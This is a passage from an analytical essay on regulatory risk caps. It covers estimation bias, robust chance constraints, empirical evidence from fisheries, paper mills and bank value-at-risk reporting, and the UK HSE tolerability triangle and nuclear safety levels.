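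This can happen even if all ten assessments are honest, because the company need only act on one that puts the risk below the limit. The 82% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If all ten assessments rest on the same faulty model of how gas ignites, they will tend to pass or fail together, and the figure drops back towards 16%. If a regulator saw all ten independent assessments and averaged them on the logarithmic scale, the unsafe option would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

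Profit makes the selection worse. On the benefit curve from the last section, an option with three times the allowed risk earns about £346 million a year, and one with a third of the allowed risk earns about £115 million. A company that picks the most profitable option that passes will take the riskier one whenever a faulty estimate lets it pass.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a related effect in estimates of value. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst's estimates of them are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that project should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The bias comes from choosing the highest estimate. It shrinks but remains when the projects really differ in value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that when the true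 values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best project 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen project's value by 0.54 on average, not by 0.22 as the original paper stated.

A cap selects options by a threshold as well as by rank. Marks (2013) describes a "satisficer's curse", a systematic overvaluation that arises whenever someone chooses an option because its estimate clears a bar. With a risk cap, the options that pass are on average ones whose risk the analysts underestimated. If nearly every candidate has a true risk of a hundredth of the cap, an error of a factor of 3 changes almost nothing. The bias matters when many candidates are near or above the cap, where a maximiser has a strong incentive to look.

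Testing does not remove the problem when the cap is very low. A company that runs an unsafe option (true risk 3 in 10,000) through 1,000 simulated years will see no catastrophe about 74% of the time, and may record the risk as zero. It would need about 30,000 simulated years without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk is under 1 in 10,000. In *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Deo and Murthy (2025) used a computer to optimise over a sample of 1,000 observations in a transport problem. The chosen plans fell well short of the required reliability once the allowed failure rate was below 1%, and their true failure rate never got below 0.1%, however strict the target.

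The underwater vehicle is a small example of the same thing. Besides the two methods above, Ono and Williams tried one that planned directly against 20 simulated futures. Its plan had the best score of the three, 51.1, but it crashed in 8.5% of 100,000 fresh simulations, against a cap of 5%. This doesn't always happen, and in their later paper the same sampling method averaged a failure rate of 2.8% over 237 random problems with the same cap. But the pattern is common enough that *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) starts from the observation that sampling methods score well but often break the constraint, while conservative methods comply but score lower.

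Estimation errors also compound across operators. If a hundred operators each believe their risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 3 in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3%. With 10,000 operators, it is 95%. Even without any selection, uncertainty about a risk tends to raise its average. If a plant's estimate is 1 in 10,000 and the true risk is equally likely to be three times that or a third of it, the average is about 1.7 in 10,000, because tripling the estimate adds more risk than dividing it by three removes.

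Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand. Suppose plants of this kind typically have a risk of 3 in 10,000, give or take a factor of 3, and a new assessment with the same margin of error puts one plant's risk at 1 in 10,000. The two figures deserve equal weight, so the best single guess is about 1.7 in 10,000, which is above the cap of 1 in 10,000. The plant would need an assessment of 1 in 30,000 to pass. I think this is the most sensible correction where a track record exists. A new kind of catastrophe may have no such record, in which case the starting expectation is also open to dispute.

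### Requiring the cap to hold under every plausible model

The standard reply in the chance-constraint literature is to replace the single probability model with an ambiguity set, which contains all the models that fit what is known. The planner then requires the probability of catastrophe to be at most ε under every model in the set. This is called a distributionally robust, or ambiguous, chance constraint. In *Ambiguous Joint Chance Constraints under Mean and Dispersion Information*, Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2016) contrast this pessimistic version with an optimistic one, which requires the cap to hold under at least one model in the set. They present the optimistic version as suited to people who like ambiguity. A company that is free to choose which plausible model to show the regulator in effect has to meet only the optimistic version.

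Suppose the regulator in the example treats any true risk up to three times the estimate as plausible. An option then needs an estimate of 1 in 30,000 or less to pass. The unsafe option passes a single assessment about 2% of the time instead of 16%, and at least one of ten about 21% of the time instead of 82%. If the regulator allows for errors of up to a factor of 9, the chance of passing at least one of ten falls to about 1%.

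Even an operator whose estimate is exactly right must now run at a third of the old cap, which cuts its benefit from £200 million a year to £115 million. If a catastrophe would cost £100 billion, the extra caution makes things worse, because the operator's net gain falls from £190 million to £112 million. The caution helps if a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion, since the net loss then shrinks from £800 million to £218 million.

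Meeting the cap for every distribution in the ambiguity set can require a far larger safety margin when the set is broad. Suppose engineers are designing a sea wall, knowing only the mean of the yearly peak water level and its standard deviation, which is half a metre. If peaks follow a normal distribution, a wall 1.9 metres above the mean keeps the chance of flooding at 1 in 10,000. To meet that cap for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the wall must be about 50 metres above the mean. Tightening the cap to 1 in a million raises these heights to 2.4 metres if peaks are normally distributed and 500 metres if the cap must hold for every such distribution.

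Deo and Murthy prove a general version of this. As the allowed probability shrinks, several of the most widely used ambiguity sets, including those based on means and variances, lead to "exponentially higher costs". Sets that include information about how each uncertain quantity behaves on its own keep the extra cost within a constant or logarithmic factor. So robustness is affordable if engineers know something about the extremes of each quantity, such as water level, even if they don't know how the extremes of different quantities are related. If they know little about the extremes, they must either pay for the 50-metre wall or rule out some distributions without much evidence. A company that wants a cheaper wall will be tempted to rule out many of them.

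A robust constraint is still a cap. Hanasusanto and colleagues cite results showing that, for some ambiguity sets, it is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint with an adjusted limit. In the factor-of-3 example, the adjusted limit is an estimated risk of 1 in 30,000, and an operator who would still gain from taking more risk at that point will aim for exactly that estimate.

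## Whether organisations in practice use up the risk they are allowed

An operator who gains from risk and pays nothing for it below the cap should end up at the cap. Researchers cannot test this directly by comparing the true risk at many plants with each plant's limit, because nobody can observe a true risk of, say, 9 in 100,000 a year. They have instead studied limits on frequent harms that they can measure, such as tonnes of fish caught, kilograms of pollutant released and days of heavy trading losses. There is much less evidence on catastrophes, and most of it comes from consultants who work on chemical plants.

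### Fishing up to the limit

Fishing nearly meets the theory's conditions, because a boat earns more by catching more, and the fish it leaves mostly benefit other boats. For a long time, fishery managers also tended to use one number as both the limit and the target.

The US plan for summer flounder, for example, aimed for the highest fishing rate it allowed. Biologists measure fishing pressure by the fishing mortality rate, F. At an F of 1.4, only about 20% of the flounder alive in one year are still alive the next. As the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in NRDC v. Daley (2000), the plan's basic goal was to achieve Fmax, the rate that gives the largest harvest from one class of fish over its life span. Fishing above Fmax counted as overfishing, so a manager who met the goal exactly would have had no margin. If estimates of the stock are as likely to be too high as too low,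 aiming at Fmax leads to overfishing about half the time.

The quota for 1999 did worse than that. The court found it unreasonable because it had only an 18% chance of meeting the target fishing rate, according to the National Academies' *Science and Its Role in the National Marine Fisheries Service* (2002). NRDC, the environmental group that brought the case, quotes the ruling in *Environmentalists Win Lawsuit to Protect Summer Flounder*. The court said that only in the "Bizarro world" of Superman comics could a measure "at least four times as likely to fail as to succeed" comply with the law.

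The fishing industry has also complained that quotas were too cautious. Environmental Law Reporter's *Fishermen's Dock Coop., Inc. v. Brown* describes a dispute over a quota with an 81% chance of producing the planned rate for 1994. The court upheld that quota over a less strict alternative with a 59% chance. In both cases the government chose the quota, and that choice could use up half the allowed risk, or exceed it, before any fishing began.

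The *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement*, a UN treaty, separates the limit from the target. Under the treaty (Centre for International Law text), managers should keep the risk of exceeding a limit "very low", but need only avoid exceeding a target on average. The treaty treats the fishing rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support year after year, as a minimum standard for the limit. Managers who used to aim at that rate would therefore have to aim lower.

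Not everyone did so. A paper hosted by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, quotes Atlantic tuna scientists who noticed a potential conflict with their own convention, which implies that this rate is the target. The Mediterranean fisheries commission, the GFCM (2014), still suggested maximum sustainable yield as a target almost twenty years after the treaty, and cited the treaty in support.

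The US put a buffer into its rules for annual catch limits. Scientists estimate the catch at which overfishing begins, and managers work out an "acceptable biological catch". The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines* (2019) says this second figure accounts for scientific uncertainty and the regional council's risk policy. The buffer between the two figures can be small. One council on the Atlantic coast accepted a 40% probability of overfishing for a typical healthy stock. This 40% limit is itself a probability cap, and a council that wants the largest catch will use all of it.

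In *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues (2012) examined whether fleets catch what the quota allows, using data on 345 fish stocks around the world from 2000 to 2004. They compared fisheries that had only a quota for the whole fleet with "catch share" fisheries, which divide the quota among individuals or groups, and with fisheries that limit effort, for example by restricting days at sea. Governments don't introduce catch shares at random, and the researchers tried to allow for this by comparing fisheries that were about equally likely to have them.

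Catches stayed closer to the quota under catch shares. Fishers often pay a penalty for exceeding their own share, and in many fisheries they can trade shares during the year. A boat with 20 tonnes of unused quota can sell it to a boat that has run out, so those 20 tonnes of fish are more likely to be caught. Trading also helps boats avoid exceeding their shares. Closer tracking therefore protects the stock if the fleet used to exceed its quota, but adds to the pressure on it if the fleet used to leave some unused. Melnychuk and colleagues expected this, arguing that catch shares could raise fishing in an underused stock and lower it in an overused one.

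The quotas also restrained fishing. Over-exploitation occurred in 9% of stocks under catch shares and 13% under fleet-wide quotas, against 41% under effort controls. But Melnychuk and colleagues found no evidence that either kind of quota left more fish in the sea, and region mattered more than any other variable they examined. Some fleets also catch much less than their quotas allow. A trawler that catches several species at once may have to stop when it reaches the quota for a rare one, even if it has plenty left for the others.

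### Paper mills that stay far below their permits

American pulp and paper mills are probably the best-documented example of organisations not using up the risk they are allowed. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 large mills in 28 states over 168 months between 1990 and 2004. Average discharges were about 30% of the permitted level for suspended solids and below 40% for organic waste that uses up oxygen in the water. In an average month, only about 1% of mills broke their limits.

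The mills reported these figures themselves and may have understated them. But an employee could go to prison for lying, and reported discharges did not differ detectably when inspectors were more active.

Mills discharge less than they are allowed partly because they can't control their discharges exactly. Bacteria break down much of the waste, often in outdoor basins, and a change in temperature or acidity can make the bacteria less effective. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills whose typical discharge was less than half the permitted level. A mill that aimed at 95% of its limit would often exceed it.

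If mills keep a margin to avoid fines, they should widen it when a fine seems more likely. Shimshack and Ward found that in the year after a state fined one mill, discharges from the other mills in that state fell by about 6% for organic waste and 8% for solids. Mills already well within their permits cut their discharges too. The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the fines at random among the mills, which makes a coincidence less likely.

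The states issued only 39 of these fines in the whole period, averaging about $32,700. These fines seem few and small for such a broad response. But Shimshack and Ward point out that a mill should compare a fine with the extra profit from one month's violation. They add that a fine may signal that the regulator is ready to impose harsher penalties.

Uncertainty explained the response for organic waste fairly well, but uncertainty alone did not explain the response for solids. The same treatment removes both pollutants, so mills that feared a violation for organic waste seem to have cut solids as a side effect.

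A 6% response to a fine is too small to explain the 60% gap between the average mill's discharge and its limit, and Shimshack and Ward do not try to account for that gap. Earlier researchers suggested that customers and local communities put pressure on firms, or that firms bought more treatment capacity than they needed because they expected tighter standards. These findings therefore don't establish that fear of fines produced the whole margin, or that a regulator could expect the same margin in another industry.

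### Banks that overstated their risk until the crisis

Banking regulators use a bank's value at risk to decide how much capital it must hold. They do not set a limit on it like the one the investor faces in Basak and Shapiro's model. The bank estimates the figure itself, so a bank that wants to hold as little capital as it can has a reason to report a low number.

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, obtained daily figures from six large US banks for January 1998 to March 2000. Each bank was supposed to report a value at risk, meaning a loss that it would exceed on 1 trading day in 100. On average, the banks exceeded their reported figures on fewer than 1 day in 200. Four of them reported figures from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that would have met this standard.

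Some of this may have been caution, but the banks also counted fee income in their trading profits and left it out of their risk models, which made large losses look rarer than the models predicted. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, adds that supervisors punish a bank for underestimating risk but not for overestimating it. That would give a bank a reason to leave a margin, much as the mills did.

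The average also hides how bad the exceptions were. Almost all of them occurred between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. At two of the banks, the typical exception exceeded the reported figure by about the amount of that figure, and at a third bank by more than three times that amount. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that a simple statistical model, fitted only to each bank's past profits and losses, gave lower figures on average without losses exceeding them by more, because it reacted faster when markets became volatile. The banks therefore held extra capital in quiet times but were still not much safer in the bad months.

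The same thing happened on a larger scale ten years later. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) reports that banks' VaR figures were highly conservative before the financial crisis, but that during the crisis losses exceeded them too often and in clusters.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, suspected that this was partly deliberate. They collected 497 quarterly reports from large banks in the US, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. An accurate figure should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter.

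| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

Someone who saw only the last row would think the banks' estimates were about right.

Banks whose equity capital had fallen went on to have more exceptions than the others, even after the researchers allowed for conditions that affected every bank in the same quarter. This suggests that a sudden crisis, which could produce the pattern without any dishonesty, does not explain it alone. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Weak banks benefit most from a low risk estimate because raising capital is expensive for them.

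Begley and colleagues tested whether weak banks simply had worse models. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year faces no extra capital charge, while a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher charge. A bank that has already crossed that line therefore has less to lose from another exception. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Worse models are an unlikely explanation, because there is no obvious reason for model quality to change so sharply at that point.

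This is the doctored estimate described earlier. Begley and colleagues found that the link between low capital and under-reporting was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when accurate estimates mattered most. A bank that under-reported its risk could save capital immediately and pay a penalty only later, if at all.

### Targets for accidents that may never happen

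A major fire or toxic release at a chemical plant is much closer to the catastrophes that a probability cap is meant to prevent. Engineers there often use layer of protection analysis, which estimates how often an accident would happen given the plant's independent safeguards, and compare the result with a target frequency. If the estimate is ten times the target, they may specify an automatic shutdown system reliable enough to reduce it tenfold.

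Safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (2018) that companies often choose risk tolerability targets badly. Similar plants with similar hazards may use targets that differ by orders of magnitude. Engineers confuse the risk to one person with the total risk to a group, or apply the limit for a whole site to a single accident. The consultants also warn that people doing the analysis commonly lose sight of the duty to keep reducing risk.

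If a target is too lenient, the plant has too little protection, and if it is too strict, the company has to buy a very reliable shutdown system for a minor hazard. Stanley and colleagues still want companies to use targets. For an accident that would kill one person, they propose a target of 1 in 10,000 a year at an existing plant and 1 in 100,000 at a new one. They divide these figures by ten for an accident that would kill ten people.

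Both proposals already include a tenfold reduction to leave room for other accidents on the same site. This is a sensible way to handle risks adding up, but it assumes about ten similar hazards. A site with fifty could meet every target and still have five times the intended total risk. For existing plants, the consultants expect the company to justify the remaining risk separately, partly by considering measures, such as training, that the analysis can't include.

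This criticism is consistent with a team stopping at the limit, but it is weak evidence that teams at real plants do so. Stanley and colleagues draw on their consulting experience and a review of company guidance, and don't measure how close plants are to the limit. Some of the companies they reviewed aimed for the level the regulator regards as broadly acceptable, which is far below the limit.

Rocket launches might allow a better test, because the operator must calculate the danger to the public before each flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the expected number of public casualties to 1 in 10,000 for each launch, and the same for each re-entry. To find out whether operators use up this allowance, a researcher would need the calculated risk of each flight and the safer routes or designs that the operator turned down.

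### Drivers and safety devices

Risk compensation, the tendency to behave less carefully when something makes an activity safer, is a different effect from risk-filling, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for risk-filling. A driver with a seat belt may go faster because a crash would hurt her less, but no rule has given her an allowance of risk to use up. She weighs the time she saves against her own safety, so she may offset some of the belt's benefit or none of it. An operator at a binding cap has a reason to offset the whole safety gain, as the company with the better relief valve did.

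Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, argued that American drivers had offset nearly all the benefit of legally required safety devices. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been about 20% higher without these devices, but he concluded that regulation had not reduced deaths. His data over time suggested that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians were being killed, although his comparison between states did not show the same pattern.

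Later evidence gives this view less support. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data on seat-belt use across the US and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the federal government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Complete compensation is therefore a poor assumption, at least where the people taking the risk also bear much of it.

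### Why some organisations leave a margin

Random variation matters most when an organisation finds out about it too late to correct for it. A fishing boat needs little margin because it can weigh its catch as it fishes and stop when it reaches its quota. A mill needs more, because if the bacteria that treat its wastewater fail, it can't take back what it has already discharged. Both the boat and the mill soon learn whether they broke the limit, and so does the regulator.

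A company that runs a plant at twice a cap of 1 in 10,000 a year will have no explosion in 99.98% of years. The excess risk almost never shows up as a violation, so the company lacks the mills' main reason for caution. It would leave a margin only if it expected an inspector to recalculate the risk and punish it for a result above the cap. Even then, the banks' behaviour suggests that it might find it cheaper to change the calculation.

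How much of a limit gets used also depends on whether companies can trade it. A mill usually can't sell the unused part of its permit. If it could, a mill that discharged 40% of its allowance might sell the rest to a mill that wanted to discharge more, and total pollution could rise without anyone exceeding a permit. A regulator who allowed trading because mills were well below their limits might therefore eliminate that margin. Banks can't sell unused risk either, but reporting a lower figure frees capital they can use elsewhere, which is a similar temptation.

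Discharging less was also fairly cheap for the mills in one respect, since a single treatment process removes two pollutants. But it wasn't free, and Shimshack and Ward cite earlier work that rejected the idea that extra discharges were worth almost nothing to a mill. For a fishing boat, the cost of staying below the quota is the income from the fish it doesn't sell.

Reputation can make up for some of this. Shimshack and Ward cite studies in which large firms that dealt more with the public were more likely to join a voluntary programme to cut toxic emissions. But customers can only reward a difference they can see, and a plant with a risk of 1 in 100,000 looks the same from outside as one with a risk of 9 in 100,000.

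Victims can sue after an accident, so legal liability does not depend on anyone noticing the risk in advance. It works well enough when the company can pay for the damage. In the earlier example, an operator would keep its risk below the cap only if it took into account a loss of more than £1 trillion. A company worth £1 billion can lose only £1 billion, whether the catastrophe costs £100 billion or £10 trillion, so the threat of being sued would not make it reduce its risk below the cap.

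## The UK's three regions of risk and the numbers that divide them

The British duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable gives a company a reason to go below a cap even without pressure from lawsuits or customers. The numbers now associated with this duty originated in an argument about a nuclear power station.

In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power stations. HSE responded with a document (HSE 1988), in which it recalled that Layfield also thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk and that people had too little information to understand risk. HSE revised the document in 1992 after a public consultation. The HSE official William Holmes writes in *The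 UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* that the document was meant to get beyond the premise that things are either safe or unsafe.

Other regulators and industries took up the idea, and HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to every hazard under the Health and Safety at Work Act.

### What each region allows

HSE pictures risk as a triangle with the greatest risks at the top and two lines across it.

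Above the upper line, a risk is unacceptable whatever the activity's benefits. The operator must change the activity until the risk falls below the line, or give it up, unless there are exceptional reasons to carry on. HSE gives the example of emergency services saving lives. Regulators can also place an activity in this region without calculating its risk. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because regulators found no way of controlling exposure that they trusted to work in practice.

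Between the two lines, people tolerate a risk in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity. The operator must assess the risk properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically in case new knowledge or techniques make a further reduction possible. An unchanged plant that met the duty ten years ago may fail it today because, for example, a better valve is now available.

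Below the lower line, HSE regards the risk as insignificant and adequately controlled. Inspectors do not usually ask the operator to reduce it further, but the operator must still do so where reasonably practicable.

HSE calls the middle region "tolerable" because the word does not mean "acceptable". Society as a whole tolerates a risk when it is willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, confident that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. An individual neighbour of the plant may still object. Unlike a bare cap, this permission also depends on the operator maintaining its safeguards. An operator that neglects them loses part of the justification for the risk, even if the probability stays below the upper line.

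The triangle resembles Huemer's threshold rule, with a ban above the limit and weighing below it. HSE says the upper region rests mainly on equity, the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain level of protection. In the middle and lower regions, HSE mainly compares the benefits of a safety measure with its costs.

Whatever the estimated risk, HSE also expects operators in all three regions to follow relevant good practice, meaning established controls that it accepts as a starting point. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even if someone uses the machine for only a minute. This gives some protection against doctored estimates, because a factory can't justify removing the guard by calculating that an accident is unlikely.

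### The 2001 figures

HSE attached numbers to the lines only for risks of death, and it called them guidelines to interpret with common sense, not rigid benchmarks.

| Risk | Upper line (per year) | Lower line (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | None given |

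These figures rest on different kinds of reasons. HSE justified the lower line by comparing it with risks people already live with. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in any one year is about 1 in 100, so an extra risk of 1 in a million increases it by one part in ten thousand. People accept risks of that size or larger when they use gas and electricity or travel by air. HSE added that such activities often prevent more deaths than they cause. Electricity kills a few people every year, but it also runs life-support machines and heats homes.

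The upper line for workers, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, is a judgement about what could be just tolerable for a substantial group over a large part of a working life. Someone who worked at that level of risk for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. HSE set the line for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 per year, because they have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".

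The figure for large accidents came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that level of risk, and warned that it might not suit different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

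HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the average risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related trades, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying. All three risks were less than a tenth of the workers' limit. These are averages over whole industries, so some jobs could have been much closer to the limit.

HSE attributes this gap to how the limits were set, rather than to the duty. The limits reflect international agreements and were set with the hardest activities to control in mind, so most British industries could meet them comfortably. A generous limit would leave the same gap even if no one tried to reduce risk below it. HSE also says that a hazard risky enough to approach the limit usually alarms the public, and that this alarm often matters far more than the limit does in deciding whether the risk is unacceptable.

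The 2001 rules on hazardous chemicals show how a lenient cap can work alongside the duty. For substances with serious health effects and no identifiable safe level, regulators set a maximum exposure limit at the lowest level that was reasonably practicable in the activity where exposure was hardest to control. Employers had to keep exposure under this limit, and as far below it as was reasonably practicable. A factory that could easily reduce exposure to a tenth of the limit was therefore not allowed to stop at nine-tenths.

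HSE applied stricter thresholds to new housing near hazardous plants. It advised against most developments where a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the upper limit for the public. It did so because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs less than making an existing plant safer.

### One person's death and a catastrophe

The upper line mostly caps the chance that a given person will die, rather than the probability of a catastrophe.

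In an invented example, a plant has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill everyone within a kilometre. A resident within that distance who never leaves home faces a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, half the upper line for the public, whether she has three neighbours or 5,000.

The figure for accidents that kill 50 or more is meant to deal with this, but by itself it sets the same limit for 50 deaths as for 5,000. In guidance for major chemical sites, which HSE has since withdrawn, it extended the figure to accidents of other sizes by assuming that an accident with ten times the deaths should be a tenth as frequent. By that rule, an accident that kills 5,000 people is intolerable above 1 in 500,000 a year, and the risk from the plant in the example is 25 times that limit.

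However, the same guidance stated that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based", meaning the concern was how many people might die together. Companies were to adopt low-cost measures voluntarily in the short term and look for larger reductions when old plant was due for replacement. So at chemical sites, HSE did not enforce the part of the framework closest to a cap on the probability of catastrophe.

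HSE anticipated some of the ways an operator can exploit the choice of unit. It assesses all the chemical units that one company controls at one location as a single activity, so the company can't claim a separate allowance for each tank. It also assesses risk for a hypothetical person, such as someone who works exactly 40 hours a week. Otherwise an employer could reduce each worker's risk by regularly replacing workers, without making the job safer. Neither rule stops total risk from growing as companies open new sites.

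### The line where inspectors stop

Regulators use the lower line to decide where to focus their attention, but operators still have a duty to reduce risk below it. In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE assumed that further measures below this line would not be reasonably practicable if the site already followed good practice. It still expected the operator to consider measures that were obvious and cheap.

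HSE sometimes also pushed to reduce risks that were already below the line. Between 1994 and 1999, the public's average risk of death from gas (fires, explosions and carbon monoxide) was about 1 in 1.5 million a year. But some landlords were skipping simple safety checks on heaters, which put their tenants at higher risk than average. HSE took enforcement action against these landlords and publicised the need for annual checks.

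This matters for risk-filling because an operator that cares only about satisfying inspectors, rather than the duty itself, could treat the lower line as its cap. It would make the reductions inspectors demanded until its estimate reached 1 in a million, then stop, even if the next reduction cost almost nothing. The risk to the public would still be a hundred times lower than if the operator stopped at the upper line. The operator would also have a reason to doctor an estimate slightly above the lower line, since getting below it would end most of the pressure from inspectors.

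The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, has had trouble with the names of these lines. Its upper line is the Basic Safety Level (BSL). According to the consultancy Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, this was called the Basic Safety Limit until a revision in the 2000s recast every number except the legal limits as a target. The lower line in ONR's 2014 principles is the Basic Safety Objective (BSO), and an "objective" sounds like something to aim for. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, in a safety report for a new reactor design, cites HSE guidance that meeting the BSOs can be an important part of showing that risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

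In July 2026 ONR (2026) proposed replacing the BSOs with "Regulatory Focus Levels", which it said are not targets for dutyholders. The draft principles, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), tell inspectors not to seek improvements once risk is below this level, provided the risk estimate is credible, though inspectors may still examine the estimate and the arguments for it. The new name makes ONR's intention clearer, but an operator that wants to avoid further demands from inspectors has the same reason as before to get its risk just below the level.

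The upper line is also less absolute than the triangle suggests. An old reactor may exceed a BSL because its designers worked to earlier standards or it has deteriorated. Under the draft, it may keep running only if the operator shows that no further reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term, and inspectors should then seek a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise they should consider shutting it down. The draft also warns them against using averages over a longer period to justify a spell of high risk.

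ONR permits lower frequencies for more harmful accidents. Under the draft's BSLs, accidents at one facility that give someone off the site a dose of 10 to 100 millisieverts may have a total frequency of up to 1 in 100 a year. For doses above 1,000 millisieverts, the figure is 1 in 10,000. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, the upper line for a site is 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower line is 1 in 10 million. Extending the Canvey Island figure to 100 deaths would give an upper line of 1 in 10,000, so the nuclear figure is ten times stricter.

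### From one in a million to 0.02 millisieverts

Nuclear sites also expose people to small doses of radiation in normal operation. To compare these doses with the lines, a regulator has to convert them into a risk of death. A common rounded assumption in radiation protection is that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of eventually dying from cancer, and that smaller doses add proportionately less.

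The dose that corresponds to the lower line is then

(1 in a million) ÷ (0.05 per sievert) = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts.

This is the BSO in the 2014 principles for a person off the site, per year of normal operation. Each year's dose adds about 1 in a million to the person's lifetime chance of dying from cancer, perhaps decades later, rather than to their chance of dying that year.

The same conversion can be applied to the other doses in the framework.

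| Dose in a year (millisieverts) | What the figure is | Added risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Legal limit for employees who work with radiation | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | Legal limit for a person off the site | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1 | Proposed Regulatory Focus Level off the site | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.02 | 2014 BSO off the site | 1 in a million |

The legal dose limit for workers corresponds to a risk exactly at HSE's upper line for workers, and the limit for the public to half of HSE's upper line for the public. For radiation, the upper line is a hard cap because the dose limits are law. The radiation regulations also require employers to restrict exposure so far as is reasonably practicable, so the limits don't replace that duty.

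The proposed off-site level is five times the 2014 figure, so it corresponds to 5 in a million on this conversion. ONR explains the change by citing the doses around nuclear sites, how accurately they can be measured, and the performance of existing and modern designs. These may be sensible reasons for choosing where inspectors spend their time. But the draft also describes the Regulatory Focus Level as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, and it still puts that boundary at 1 in a million. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless ONR assumes a much lower risk per sievert.

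The lower line for employees who work with radiation is 1 millisievert a year, which corresponds to about 50 in a million, so it was not a direct conversion of 1 in a million in the draft either.

### Where the framework stands now

On a page updated in June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 with minor changes in 2003. It is also republishing the 2001 tolerability framework as web pages and does not intend to change the principles.

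The nuclear figures are less settled. A 2025 review of nuclear regulation criticised them, and the government has appointed an expert panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk. ONR's consultation closed on 18 September 2026. ONR plans to publish the revised principles by the end of the year and to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings.

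## How the "reasonably practicable" duty decides when to stop reducing risk

Between HSE's two lines, an operator has to keep reducing risk until the next reduction would not be reasonably practicable. Judges settled most of the meaning of that phrase in a case about a coal mine.

In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a miner's widow sued the body that ran Britain's coal mines. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides of an underground road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave the mine's owner an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides, and the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

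Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and had a defence only if that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. HSE still bases its guidance on these two passages.

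Asquith called what goes on the first side of the scale the "quantum of risk". In a later Court of Appeal case, Lady Justice Smith took this to include the severity of the possible harm as well as its likelihood. On that reading, a bigger possible catastrophe justifies a bigger sacrifice to avert it, whereas a probability cap ignores how big the catastrophe would be.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the phrase to nearly every employer. Section 2 covers the health, safety and welfare of employees, and section 3 covers other people the business might put at risk, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. An injured person can't sue for breach of these general duties, but the older civil cases still influence how people understand the phrase, as the book chapter *Reasonably practicable* points out.

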